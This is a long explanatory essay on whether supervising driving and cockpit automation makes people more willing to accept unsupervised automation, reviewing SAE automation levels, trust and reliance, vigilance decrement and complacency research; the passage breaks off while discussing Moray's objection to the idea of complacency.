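# Does supervising automation lead people to accept automation without supervision? Evidence from driving and aviation

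## Supervised and unsupervised automation, and the claim that one leads to the other

Supervised automation does a task while a person watches and stands ready to take over at any moment. Unsupervised automation does the task, within stated limits, without needing anyone to watch. Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for generations, and drivers have supervised cars that steer themselves for about a decade. Cars that carry passengers with no driver are newer, and in some American cities they now share the road with supervised ones.

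Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) is a company post about a 93-year-old woman and her new car, whose software steers, brakes and accelerates. By Tesla's account, she can now run errands and visit her son, who lives 400 miles away. A footnote adds that the vehicle "is not autonomous" and that the driver must remain attentive and ready to take over at any time, so her main job on the drive to her son is to watch. According to the owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car enforces this with a cabin camera that monitors the driver's attention and with escalating warnings that the driver has to answer.

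Robotaxi passengers get the opposite instructions. In its rider rules, Waymo, which Alphabet owns, puts the driver's seat off limits and tells riders not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. If a rider touches the wheel, someone from rider support comes on and asks them not to, Waymo's Ethan Teicher told Axios (2026). The service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

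The on-ramp hypothesis is the claim that supervised use of automation prepares people to accept automation without supervision. According to the hypothesis, a driver who supervises a car and sees little go wrong comes to trust it more than its record justifies. She is then more willing to ride in, buy or vote to allow a car that nobody supervises. The claim matters to people who prefer AI assistants, whose work a person checks, to autonomous agents that act unchecked. If the hypothesis is right, years of using the assistants may prepare the public to accept the agents.

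### Who watches and who responds

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, noticing other cars and pedestrians, and reacting to them. This task doesn't include choosing the destination or route. The levels also depend on who handles the "fallback", the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions its designers allowed for. Most of the examples below come from *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE.

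| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must respond to a failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Driver | Driver | Blind-spot warning |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver, throughout | Driver, at once | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
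| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | System | Person, when the system requests it | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | System | System | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | System | System | A driverless taxi that can go anywhere |

At Level 2, or partial automation, the person behind the wheel is still driving, even if the car does all the steering and braking for an hour. At Level 3, that person may stop watching the road but must remain able to take over. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021; technically equivalent to SAE's own text) requires a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it signals the person to take over.

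A Level 4 system must handle its own failures without relying on a person to take over. In one example from ISO and SAE International, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. A system that can do this on only some of the roads within its limits remains at Level 3. Level 3 already counts as unsupervised under the definition at the start of this section, because nobody has to watch, but a person must be ready to take over. Level 4 does not need that person, so it is the clearer case of unsupervised automation. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4.

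SAE assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. The human's role also depends on how the feature is designed, not on what the person does. A driver who stops looking at the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The levels therefore specify who should be watching the road, and researchers need cameras and experiments to find out whether anyone is.

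Aviation does not use these levels, and they correspond only roughly to cockpit automation. An airliner's autopilot holds an altitude, a heading or a programmed route while the crew monitors it, which puts it nearest to Level 2. Autoland can also fly the approach and land the aircraft in thick fog. The crew still monitors it and can break off the landing and climb away, so autoland is supervised automation even when the pilots barely touch the controls. Garmin's emergency landing system for small aircraft is closer to Level 4. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start the system, which then picks an airport and lands there.

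Airlines also divide the work between two people. The pilot flying is responsible for the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, usually works the radio, and speaks up when something deviates from the plan. The driver of a Level 2 car does both jobs at once, normally without training for either, and often has a second or two to react, while a crew at cruising altitude might have minutes.

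### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trusting a machine is different from using it, and a person can do either without the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person actually leaves to the system. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator might trust the automation and intend to use it, for example, but have no time to switch it on.

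Researchers usually ask about trust in questionnaires, whereas they can observe reliance directly. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper about AI systems that explain their outputs, discusses one such measure, called weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the machine's estimate, and then gives a revised one:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

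Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.75, regardless of how much trust they would report on a questionnaire. Earlier researchers had used this number to measure trust, but according to the paper it measures reliance.

Acceptance is willingness to use, buy or permit a system, and researchers measure it by asking people what they intend to do or by recording what they do. People who will never ride in a robotaxi can still accept the technology, as a councillor does by voting to allow robotaxis in the city. Trust clearly affects acceptance. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes how failures and conflicts with a machine can lower a user's trust until the user rejects the system. However, the paper's definition of trust includes being "willing to rely" on the system, which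 overlaps with acceptance, so the two are partly linked by definition.

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One driver reported feeling very safe because they almost always keep a foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it brakes suddenly. This driver accepts the system and relies on it for most of the driving, but does not trust its braking. Their feeling of safety depends partly on being able to override the car, so it gives little reason to think they would feel safe in a car where the pedals are off limits.

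Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and link it to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Warranted trust is trust that the available evidence supports, which is slightly different from trust that matches the system's true capabilities. A driver who trusts a new system completely after one good week may be right about the system but not yet have enough evidence to justify that trust.

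### Habituation and getting used to a machine

People often say that drivers habituate to automation, usually meaning that drivers get used to it. This can include learning what the machine does well, which is reasonable. Psychologists use the word much more narrowly. *Habituation to pain*, a review of research on healthy volunteers, quotes a 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, in which a response weakens because a stimulus is repeated, and not because the senses or muscles are tired. The response also returns, at least in part, once the stimulus stops for a while. Some of the loss can persist for hours, days or weeks, and *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* attributes that lasting part to context. In its model, returning to the surroundings where the stimulus used to occur is enough to weaken the response again.

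Drivers may well habituate, in this strict sense, to the chime that alerts them when they are inattentive. If a driver who hears it dozens of times a week reacts less and less, but jumps again after two months without the car, she had habituated to it. If she has also taken up answering email while the car steers, and goes straight back to it after the break, that is behavioural adaptation, a lasting change in how people act after a new system arrives, beyond what its designers intended. The on-ramp hypothesis requires a lasting change, because a reaction that resets after two months is unlikely to determine which car somebody buys next year.

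### The five premises

The hypothesis is easier to test in pieces:

1. Supervision gets worse with use.
2. Trust grows with use.
3. That trust exceeds what the evidence warrants.
4. The trust carries over to systems that need no supervisor.
5. The carry-over changes what people use, buy or permit.

The proposed causal sequence is that people who supervise a machine check it less over time, so they miss failures that would have corrected their opinion of it. They would then come to trust the machine more than the evidence supports and extend that trust to machines that nobody supervises, which would affect sales, ridership and law.

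The claim that supervising automation leads people to accept it unsupervised fails if any of its steps is missing. If drivers supervise well, they see the failures and can adjust their trust. They might still trust the automation more than the evidence supports, because of advertising for instance, but poor supervision would not be the cause. If trust does not grow, there is no added trust to carry over to unsupervised automation. Trust can also fall. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* summarises an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which 122 participants experienced different kinds of driving-automation failure, and trust fell significantly after both malfunctions and requests to take over. If the trust is warranted, people who go on to accept driverless cars have learned something true about the machines, and it is hard to see a reason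 to object. Without carry-over, drivers' trust applies only to the car in which they acquired it. And if attitudes shift but purchases, rides and votes stay the same, only survey answers have changed.

The five premises are less likely to all be true than they seem. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole hypothesis about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power).

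The first premise can be true while the fourth is false, though its intuitive appeal tends to make the other premises seem plausible too. After a year with a Level 2 car, a driver might look at her phone more than she should, because watching is dull and the car is good at staying in its lane. She might still refuse to ride in a robotaxi, because she has also seen her car brake hard for a shadow and had to correct it herself. Boredom is enough to make her supervision worse, whatever she thinks of driverless cars.

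Whether trust carries over depends largely on how specific it is. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust is tied to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. Tesla drivers' trust seems fairly specific in this sense. In the interview passages that Suryana and colleagues extracted, drivers expressed trust in the car's lane keeping nine times and never a lack of trust, but they expressed trust in its acceleration only once and a lack of trust four times. These counts are small and come from a keyword search, but they are some evidence against a general faith in automation that would follow a driver from one vehicle to the next. Habituation is a loose parallel. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that even this very simple form of learning can be tied to the setting where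 it took place.

Lee and See, however, hold that past experience in similar situations sets a person's initial trust, which is the mechanism carry-over would require. They cite a study in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They also cite field research in which factory operators with earlier exposure to computer systems accepted new automation more readily. Both findings compare groups that differ in many ways besides their experience with machines, so they make carry-over plausible without showing that experience caused the difference.

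Bad supervision can also lead to driverless cars without any carry-over. An engineer or a regulator may argue for removing the supervisor because people supervise badly. This failure-of-supervision argument uses only the first of the five premises. It can persuade a company to build a driverless car even if every owner of a Level 2 car distrusts the idea. So the spread of robotaxis after partial automation is not, on its own, evidence that partial automation prepared the public for them.

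## Vigilance decrement: why attention fades within a single watch

The oldest support for the first premise, that supervision gets worse with use, comes from radar operators in the Second World War. British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) dates the request to 1943.

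Mackworth simulated the radar display with a device called the Clock Test and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, which the watcher had to report during a two-hour watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes.

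Psychologists have since found this vigilance decrement in many tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. On especially demanding tasks it can appear within the first few minutes. Looking or listening for infrequent signals without a break seems to be enough to cause the decline, even if the signals don't get fainter or rarer.

Mackworth also tested remedies, which *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes in its history of the field. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, and telling people how well they were doing each reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a warning in the owner's manual may not fix the problem.

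### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher can miss a signal in two quite different ways. She may be unable to tell it from the background, or she may notice something doubtful and decide not to report it. The detection rate falls either way, so *Beyond detection rate* (2025) argues against relying on it alone. Since the early 1960s many researchers have used signal detection theory to separate the two. They record the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-signals that she reports by mistake. From these they calculate

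d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the watcher tells signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she reports a signal. It is zero for someone with no bias either way and positive for someone reluctant to report.

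A hypothetical watcher starts with 85 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms, and ends the watch with 70 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms. Her d′ falls only from 1.036 + 1.645 = 2.68 to 0.524 + 2.054 = 2.58, so she can still tell signals from non-signals nearly as well as before. Her c rises from 0.30 to 0.76, which means she has become much less willing to report a signal.

A driver whose sensitivity has dropped doesn't detect a stopped lorry in time, while one whose criterion has risen notices something odd ahead but waits to see whether the car will respond.

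Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these happens during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity did fall. Klein and Feltmate recount that later evidence favored each explanation at different times. Reviewers in the 1970s thought that the change in criterion usually explained most of the decline. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

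Most watchers make very few false alarms, which makes it hard to tell a loss of sensitivity from a growing reluctance to report. Suppose the invented watcher had a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent from the beginning. The same fall in hits would then take her d′ from 3.09 to 2.58, which looks like a real loss of sensitivity. But her false-alarm rate had almost no room to fall, so a growing reluctance to report could show up only in her hits. Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it with a task in which people looked for the names of four-legged creatures. Some of the other words were lures that named creatures without four legs, and these drew more false alarms. When they compared only the real targets with the lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

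Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real and add a second one. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a while reports nothing, which can look like a change in both measures. They still think Thomson and colleagues were not justified in rejecting sensitivity loss in every kind of watch, because they left out large parts of the literature. That seems right, but the two artefacts mean that a small drop in d′ in any one experiment is weak evidence of sensitivity loss.

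### Rival explanations

Neither measure explains why people change. One account is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Another is that the watcher has too little to do and becomes drowsy or starts thinking about something else. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, uses the term "passive fatigue" for tiredness caused by this kind of monotony. A third account is that people at first expect more signals than they get, and report them less often as they learn how rare signals are.

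| Explanation | What should make the decline worse | What should reduce it | What should change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depleted attention | Faster events, harder judgements, extra tasks | Rest or a lighter load | d′ falls |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Monotony, long gaps with nothing to do | Interruptions, more engaging work | c rises, with some complete lapses |
| Adjustment to rare signals | Practice with far more signals than the real watch has | Practice at the real rate | c rises and d′ holds steady |

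Each account has some support. People who have just finished a watch tend to describe it as demanding and stressful, which fits depletion better than boredom. Mackworth's telephone call fits underload. Klein and Feltmate support adjustment by citing an analysis of 30 published studies, in which much of the rise in the criterion came from people first overestimating the number of signals and then correcting their estimate.

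In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen (2023) tested the depletion and underload explanations against each other. Their 117 participants watched 45 minutes of simulated partially automated driving and pressed a key whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 oncoming vehicles did. One group did only this task. A second group also answered eight easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

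Across all three groups, hits fell from 98.7 per cent in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8 per cent in the last, while false alarms stayed at around 2 or 3 per cent. These averages imply a fall in d′ from about 4.2 to 3.6 and a rise in c from about −0.15 to 0.25, though with so few false alarms the d′ figure is open to Thomson's objection. The general-knowledge questions helped, with that group catching 98.0 per cent of the hazards overall, against 94.5 per cent for each of the others. If drivers were only overloaded, extra questions should have hurt them, and if they were only bored, the road questions should have helped too. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes are at work, and that the road questions made drivers more engaged but cancelled that benefit by distracting them, because answering required visual attention.

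Adjustment probably also played a part, since hazards came almost twice as often in the practice session as in the drive. It can't be the whole explanation, because all three groups had the same practice, yet the criterion rose less in the group with general-knowledge questions.

Newer work also suggests a mixture of causes. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) combined a driving-based tracking task with target detection for about 12 minutes. Its two experiments supported overload, underload and a third explanation, that people shift their effort to whatever seems more worth doing. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) links disengaging from a supervisory task and losing vigilance during it to different eye-movement patterns, as would be expected if they are separate processes.

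### Watching a car drive itself

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement occurs when people supervise an automated car. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated vehicle, watching for hazards it might not handle. By the end they detected 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and distressing.

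The same team published a follow-up in 2019 with 60 drivers, most of them students. The simulated car drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight rural road in fog, past other cars that had stopped at junctions. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. Half of the drivers saw a car every two seconds, and the other half every four. The researchers also varied whether the cars alternated between the left and right of the road or appeared on either side at random.

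Drivers did worse with faster and less predictable cars, and the average detection rate fell as the drive went on. Between the first ten minutes and the last, detections fell by 6 per cent in the easiest condition and 20 per cent in the hardest. Most of the loss occurred between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers became less able to tell hazards from non-hazards (lower sensitivity) and less willing to report a hazard (a stricter criterion). The practice drive had contained about twice the proportion of hazards, which might account for the stricter criterion but not for the loss of sensitivity. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said the research showed that drivers were not staying alert and prepared to take over, and that this "gets worse as time passes".

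The team read these results as evidence for depleted attention, but that interpretation is only partly convincing. If depletion were the cause, performance should have fallen faster in the harder conditions. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to settle the question.

Ordinary driving is also monotonous, so the decline might have had little to do with automation. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee and colleagues, 2024) compared manual and automated driving. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that detections fell in both groups, but only the drivers of the automated car became less able to tell hazards from harmless vehicles and raised more false alarms. *On investigating drivers' attention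 allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) says the same experiment found no change over time in the manual group. In both accounts the automated group did worse. Reluctance to report hazards is an unlikely explanation for its rising false alarms, because a reluctant driver would report less of everything.

The result also holds on real roads. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four vehicles while doing a detection task, and performance declined more steeply when partial automation was on (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, 2024).

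Scanlon and colleagues came closest to repeating the Greenlee design, but their results were rather different. They had 28 people spend an hour monitoring a simulated automated car and another hour steering it themselves, again looking for badly parked vehicles. This time each vehicle stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. Accuracy was about 99 per cent in both conditions, and responses did not slow overall. Yet as the hour went on, participants' eyes were closed more of the time and their brain activity showed increasing fatigue. Both signs were stronger when the car drove itself. Participants probably still missed few vehicles despite their drowsiness because each one stayed in view for so long. Earlier research in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that signals become easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds.

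Drivers may also misjudge how well they are watching. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people in automated mode took longer to react to hazards than people driving for themselves, yet rated their own situational awareness higher. The drive was only about six kilometres long, so the experiment did not test whether attention fades over time. Still, drivers who don't suspect that they are missing failures have no reason to trust the car less.

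### Whether the task is to blame

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. Hancock argues that a person required to stare at a bad display designed by someone else adapts sensibly to an unreasonable job, and objects that psychologists then record the adaptation as a defect of human attention. Hancock blames the designers and argues that they should stop creating work that depends on enforced monitoring.

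Considerable evidence supports this. The difference between a third of a second and 3.5 seconds seems to have determined whether drivers missed hazards at all. In the faster conditions of the 2019 study, 1,200 stopped cars went by in 40 minutes, which is unlike any real road. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of driving vigilance and found little overlap between their tasks and the classic vigilance experiments that people cite alongside them. Szalma and colleagues (2014) found no decline over time in a task that moved the watcher through a realistic three-dimensional scene.

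Greenlee and colleagues replied to this last result that their own simulated drive also moved people through a three-dimensional scene, and performance still declined. Klein and Feltmate describe similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, which caffeine reduces, so the effect is unlikely to be just a human response to tedious instructions. Dolphins, however, which can sleep with half of the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours. Experimenters designed the animals' tasks too, so Hancock could still argue that poor task design caused the declines in rats and spiders.

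Level 2 cars impose on drivers the same enforced monitoring that Hancock criticizes. If this bad design causes the decrement, drivers of these cars will miss things whether they or the manufacturers are at fault. Hancock's remedy is also close to the failure-of-supervision argument, since one way to spare people from monitoring a machine is to build one that doesn't need monitoring.

### Minutes and months

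The decrement is well established, although its size depends heavily on the task, and it wears off quickly. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, and another in which reaction times recovered more after longer interruptions. A driver who is missing things 40 minutes into a motorway journey should therefore be watching properly again the next morning. If the decrement were the only thing affecting her attention, she would watch as closely in the first ten minutes of her hundredth drive as she did in the first ten minutes of her first.

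Practice might even make her better at watching. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that watchers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, the opposite of what the first premise requires.

However, what people learn about how often signals occur seems to outlast the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. A driver whose car hardly ever makes a mistake is training with rare signals every day, and may come to begin each journey expecting nothing to go wrong. This lasting change would come from experience of a reliable machine, as complacency does, and a night's sleep would not undo it. Testing whether it happens requires cockpit experiments on reliable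 automation and field trials that follow drivers for a month or more. If a driver watches the road less in June than she did in January, ten minutes into the same commute, the vigilance decrement cannot explain the difference.

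## Complacency: what cockpit research found about monitoring reliable machines

A complacent operator checks an automated system less often than its failure rate and the consequences of failure call for. This can happen in the first minute of a shift. Most of the classic experiments on complacency used simulated cockpits, but the best-known explanation of why people supervise machines badly came from research on industrial plants.

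Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In a highly automated plant, the operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the machine and to take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and lose the practice they need to take over.

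Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's vigilance research that a plant needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator can't check each of the computer's decisions, because the company installed it to make some decisions faster and better than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also compensate for a fault, so that the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control.

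Taking over from automation requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough spent monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice, and has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and expertise matters most. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no chance to do that.

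The two problems are connected because an operator must know a process well to notice when it is going wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, argues that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

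Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. She predicted that operators would stop monitoring a machine effectively after it had worked acceptably for a long time. About ten years later, a group of psychologists in Washington tested a similar prediction.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, described an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centered in a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges.

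Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted from its normal position. Usually the computer caught this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For half of the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block for some of them, and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Everyone was told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel but also to catch whatever the computer missed, because it was not completely reliable.

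Participants whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of its failures, while those whose computer had constant reliability caught roughly a third on average. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. Both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without the computer's help, so the constant-reliability group could spot the faults.

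*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the work in a journal along with a second experiment, for a total of 40 participants. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency seems to occur only when people have other tasks to do, which may explain why an earlier air traffic control simulation, in which people only had a display to monitor, found no loss of alertness when a computer helped them.

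Surprisingly, the 1992 report found that the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. If complacency were simply a response to a good machine, the worse machine should have produced less of it. Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and each similar experience reinforces that view. People have no reason to reconsider if the machine behaves the same way every time, even if it is mediocre.

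The experiment also shows how people can supervise poorly without finding out. If a participant missed a fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds, and no message told them they had missed it. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges would therefore see few failures and could reasonably think that the computer was doing well. The on-ramp hypothesis relies on this process to explain how poor supervision leads to excessive trust, although the experiment mainly measured how many failures people caught. Real failures are often harder to overlook. For example, a driver will usually notice when the car drifts out of its lane.

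The results are weaker evidence than they seem for the first premise, that supervision gets worse with use. The gap between the two groups grew over two hours, but according to the report, it grew because one group reached a high level while the other "remained at a low level". The second group seems to have supervised badly from the start and failed to improve, rather than got worse.

### The first failure

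Even the better computer in these experiments missed two faults every ten minutes, a very high rate by airliner standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99 per cent reliability or above, but their experiment could not show it.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran a more realistic simulation, in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. Most people caught the failure when they had nothing else to do. When they also had the joystick and fuel tasks, only about half caught it, and they were more likely to miss a late failure than an early one. The vigilance decrement, growing confidence in the machine, or both could explain the effect of timing, and a single session can't show which.

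Researchers often find that people handle the first failure of an automated system worse than later ones, and call this the first-failure effect. The usual explanation is that people expect another failure after the first. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that supervising automation leads people to accept it without supervision, because it means a single visible mistake can make someone check more.

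But the correction may be incomplete. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues switched the automation off, leaving participants to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. Those used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the group used to varying reliability. It would be useful to know how they would have done a week later, after the automation was working normally again.

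The experiment suggests the odd remedy of making reliable machines less predictable. Bainbridge had already considered adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. Airlines can avoid this problem by letting pilots experience failures in simulators instead of introducing them into aircraft.

### Where the attention goes

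In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency in terms of attention. When a person has several tasks, the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, and the person attends to the tasks that seem to need it. They reported that experts and beginners both show complacency, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

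The 1992 results only partly fit this account. People monitored well when they had no other task, which supports it. But if the constant group had moved its attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel, it should have done better at those tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. Perhaps extra attention did little to improve performance on those tasks, or perhaps the participants used it for something the study didn't measure, such as unrelated thoughts.

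The review distinguishes complacency from automation bias, which affects people who use a machine's advice to make decisions. Suppose a warning system reports a fire in a plane's left engine, while the temperature gauge beside it reads normal. A pilot who shuts down the engine without looking at the gauge makes an error of commission. If the system fails to warn of a real fire and the pilot doesn't react, the pilot makes an error of omission. Omission looks much like complacency, and a participant who relied on the green "OK" light while a gauge was going wrong could be showing either. Commission differs from complacency because the person responds promptly, but to the wrong thing. The review found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

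Asking pilots what they are thinking about is a more direct way to find out where their attention goes. Casner and Schooler did this in *Thoughts in flight* (2014) with 18 airline pilots, who averaged about 11,000 hours of flying time. Each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator into New York's Kennedy airport, meeting assigned altitudes and speeds on the way down. They could let the flight computer plan and carry out the descent, or do the planning themselves and give the autopilot one instruction at a time. Every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight (such as what came next), or something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of answers in each category.

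| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer managing the descent | 27 | 56 | 18 |
| Pilot managing the descent | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| Meeting the assigned altitude and speed | 26 | 53 | 21 |
| Missing them | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Hands off the automation controls | 24 | 52 | 25 |
| Hands on the automation controls | 47 | 51 | 2 |

When more of the work was handed to the computer, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as its designers had hoped. Their minds didn't wander any more than before. They wandered when things were going well, whichever kind of automation the pilots were using. Casner and Schooler conclude that fixing the faults in existing systems might simply lead pilots to think more about unrelated things.

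The 7 per cent represents only two answers out of 28, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots managing the descent themselves. Pilots might also hesitate to tell a NASA researcher that their minds had wandered, and Casner and Schooler believe that mind-wandering is more common on long, quiet flights than in a short, demanding simulator session with an observer in the cockpit.

It is also unclear whether a fifth of a pilot's thoughts is too much to spend on other things. Casner and Schooler cite research in which people spent about 30 per cent of their waking lives thinking about something other than what they were doing, and describe the pilots as disciplined about when they let their minds drift. A pilot who thinks about dinner while the descent is on track, and stops as soon as it isn't, could be dividing their attention sensibly.

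### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray used this point to challenge the whole idea of complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, wrote that calling behaviour complacent means to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that a person monitoring several things should rarely check the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who follows the best possible strategy will therefore miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

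A simple rule makes the objection easier to test. A look at the gauges is worth taking if

chance that a failure is waiting × cost of missing it > cost of looking

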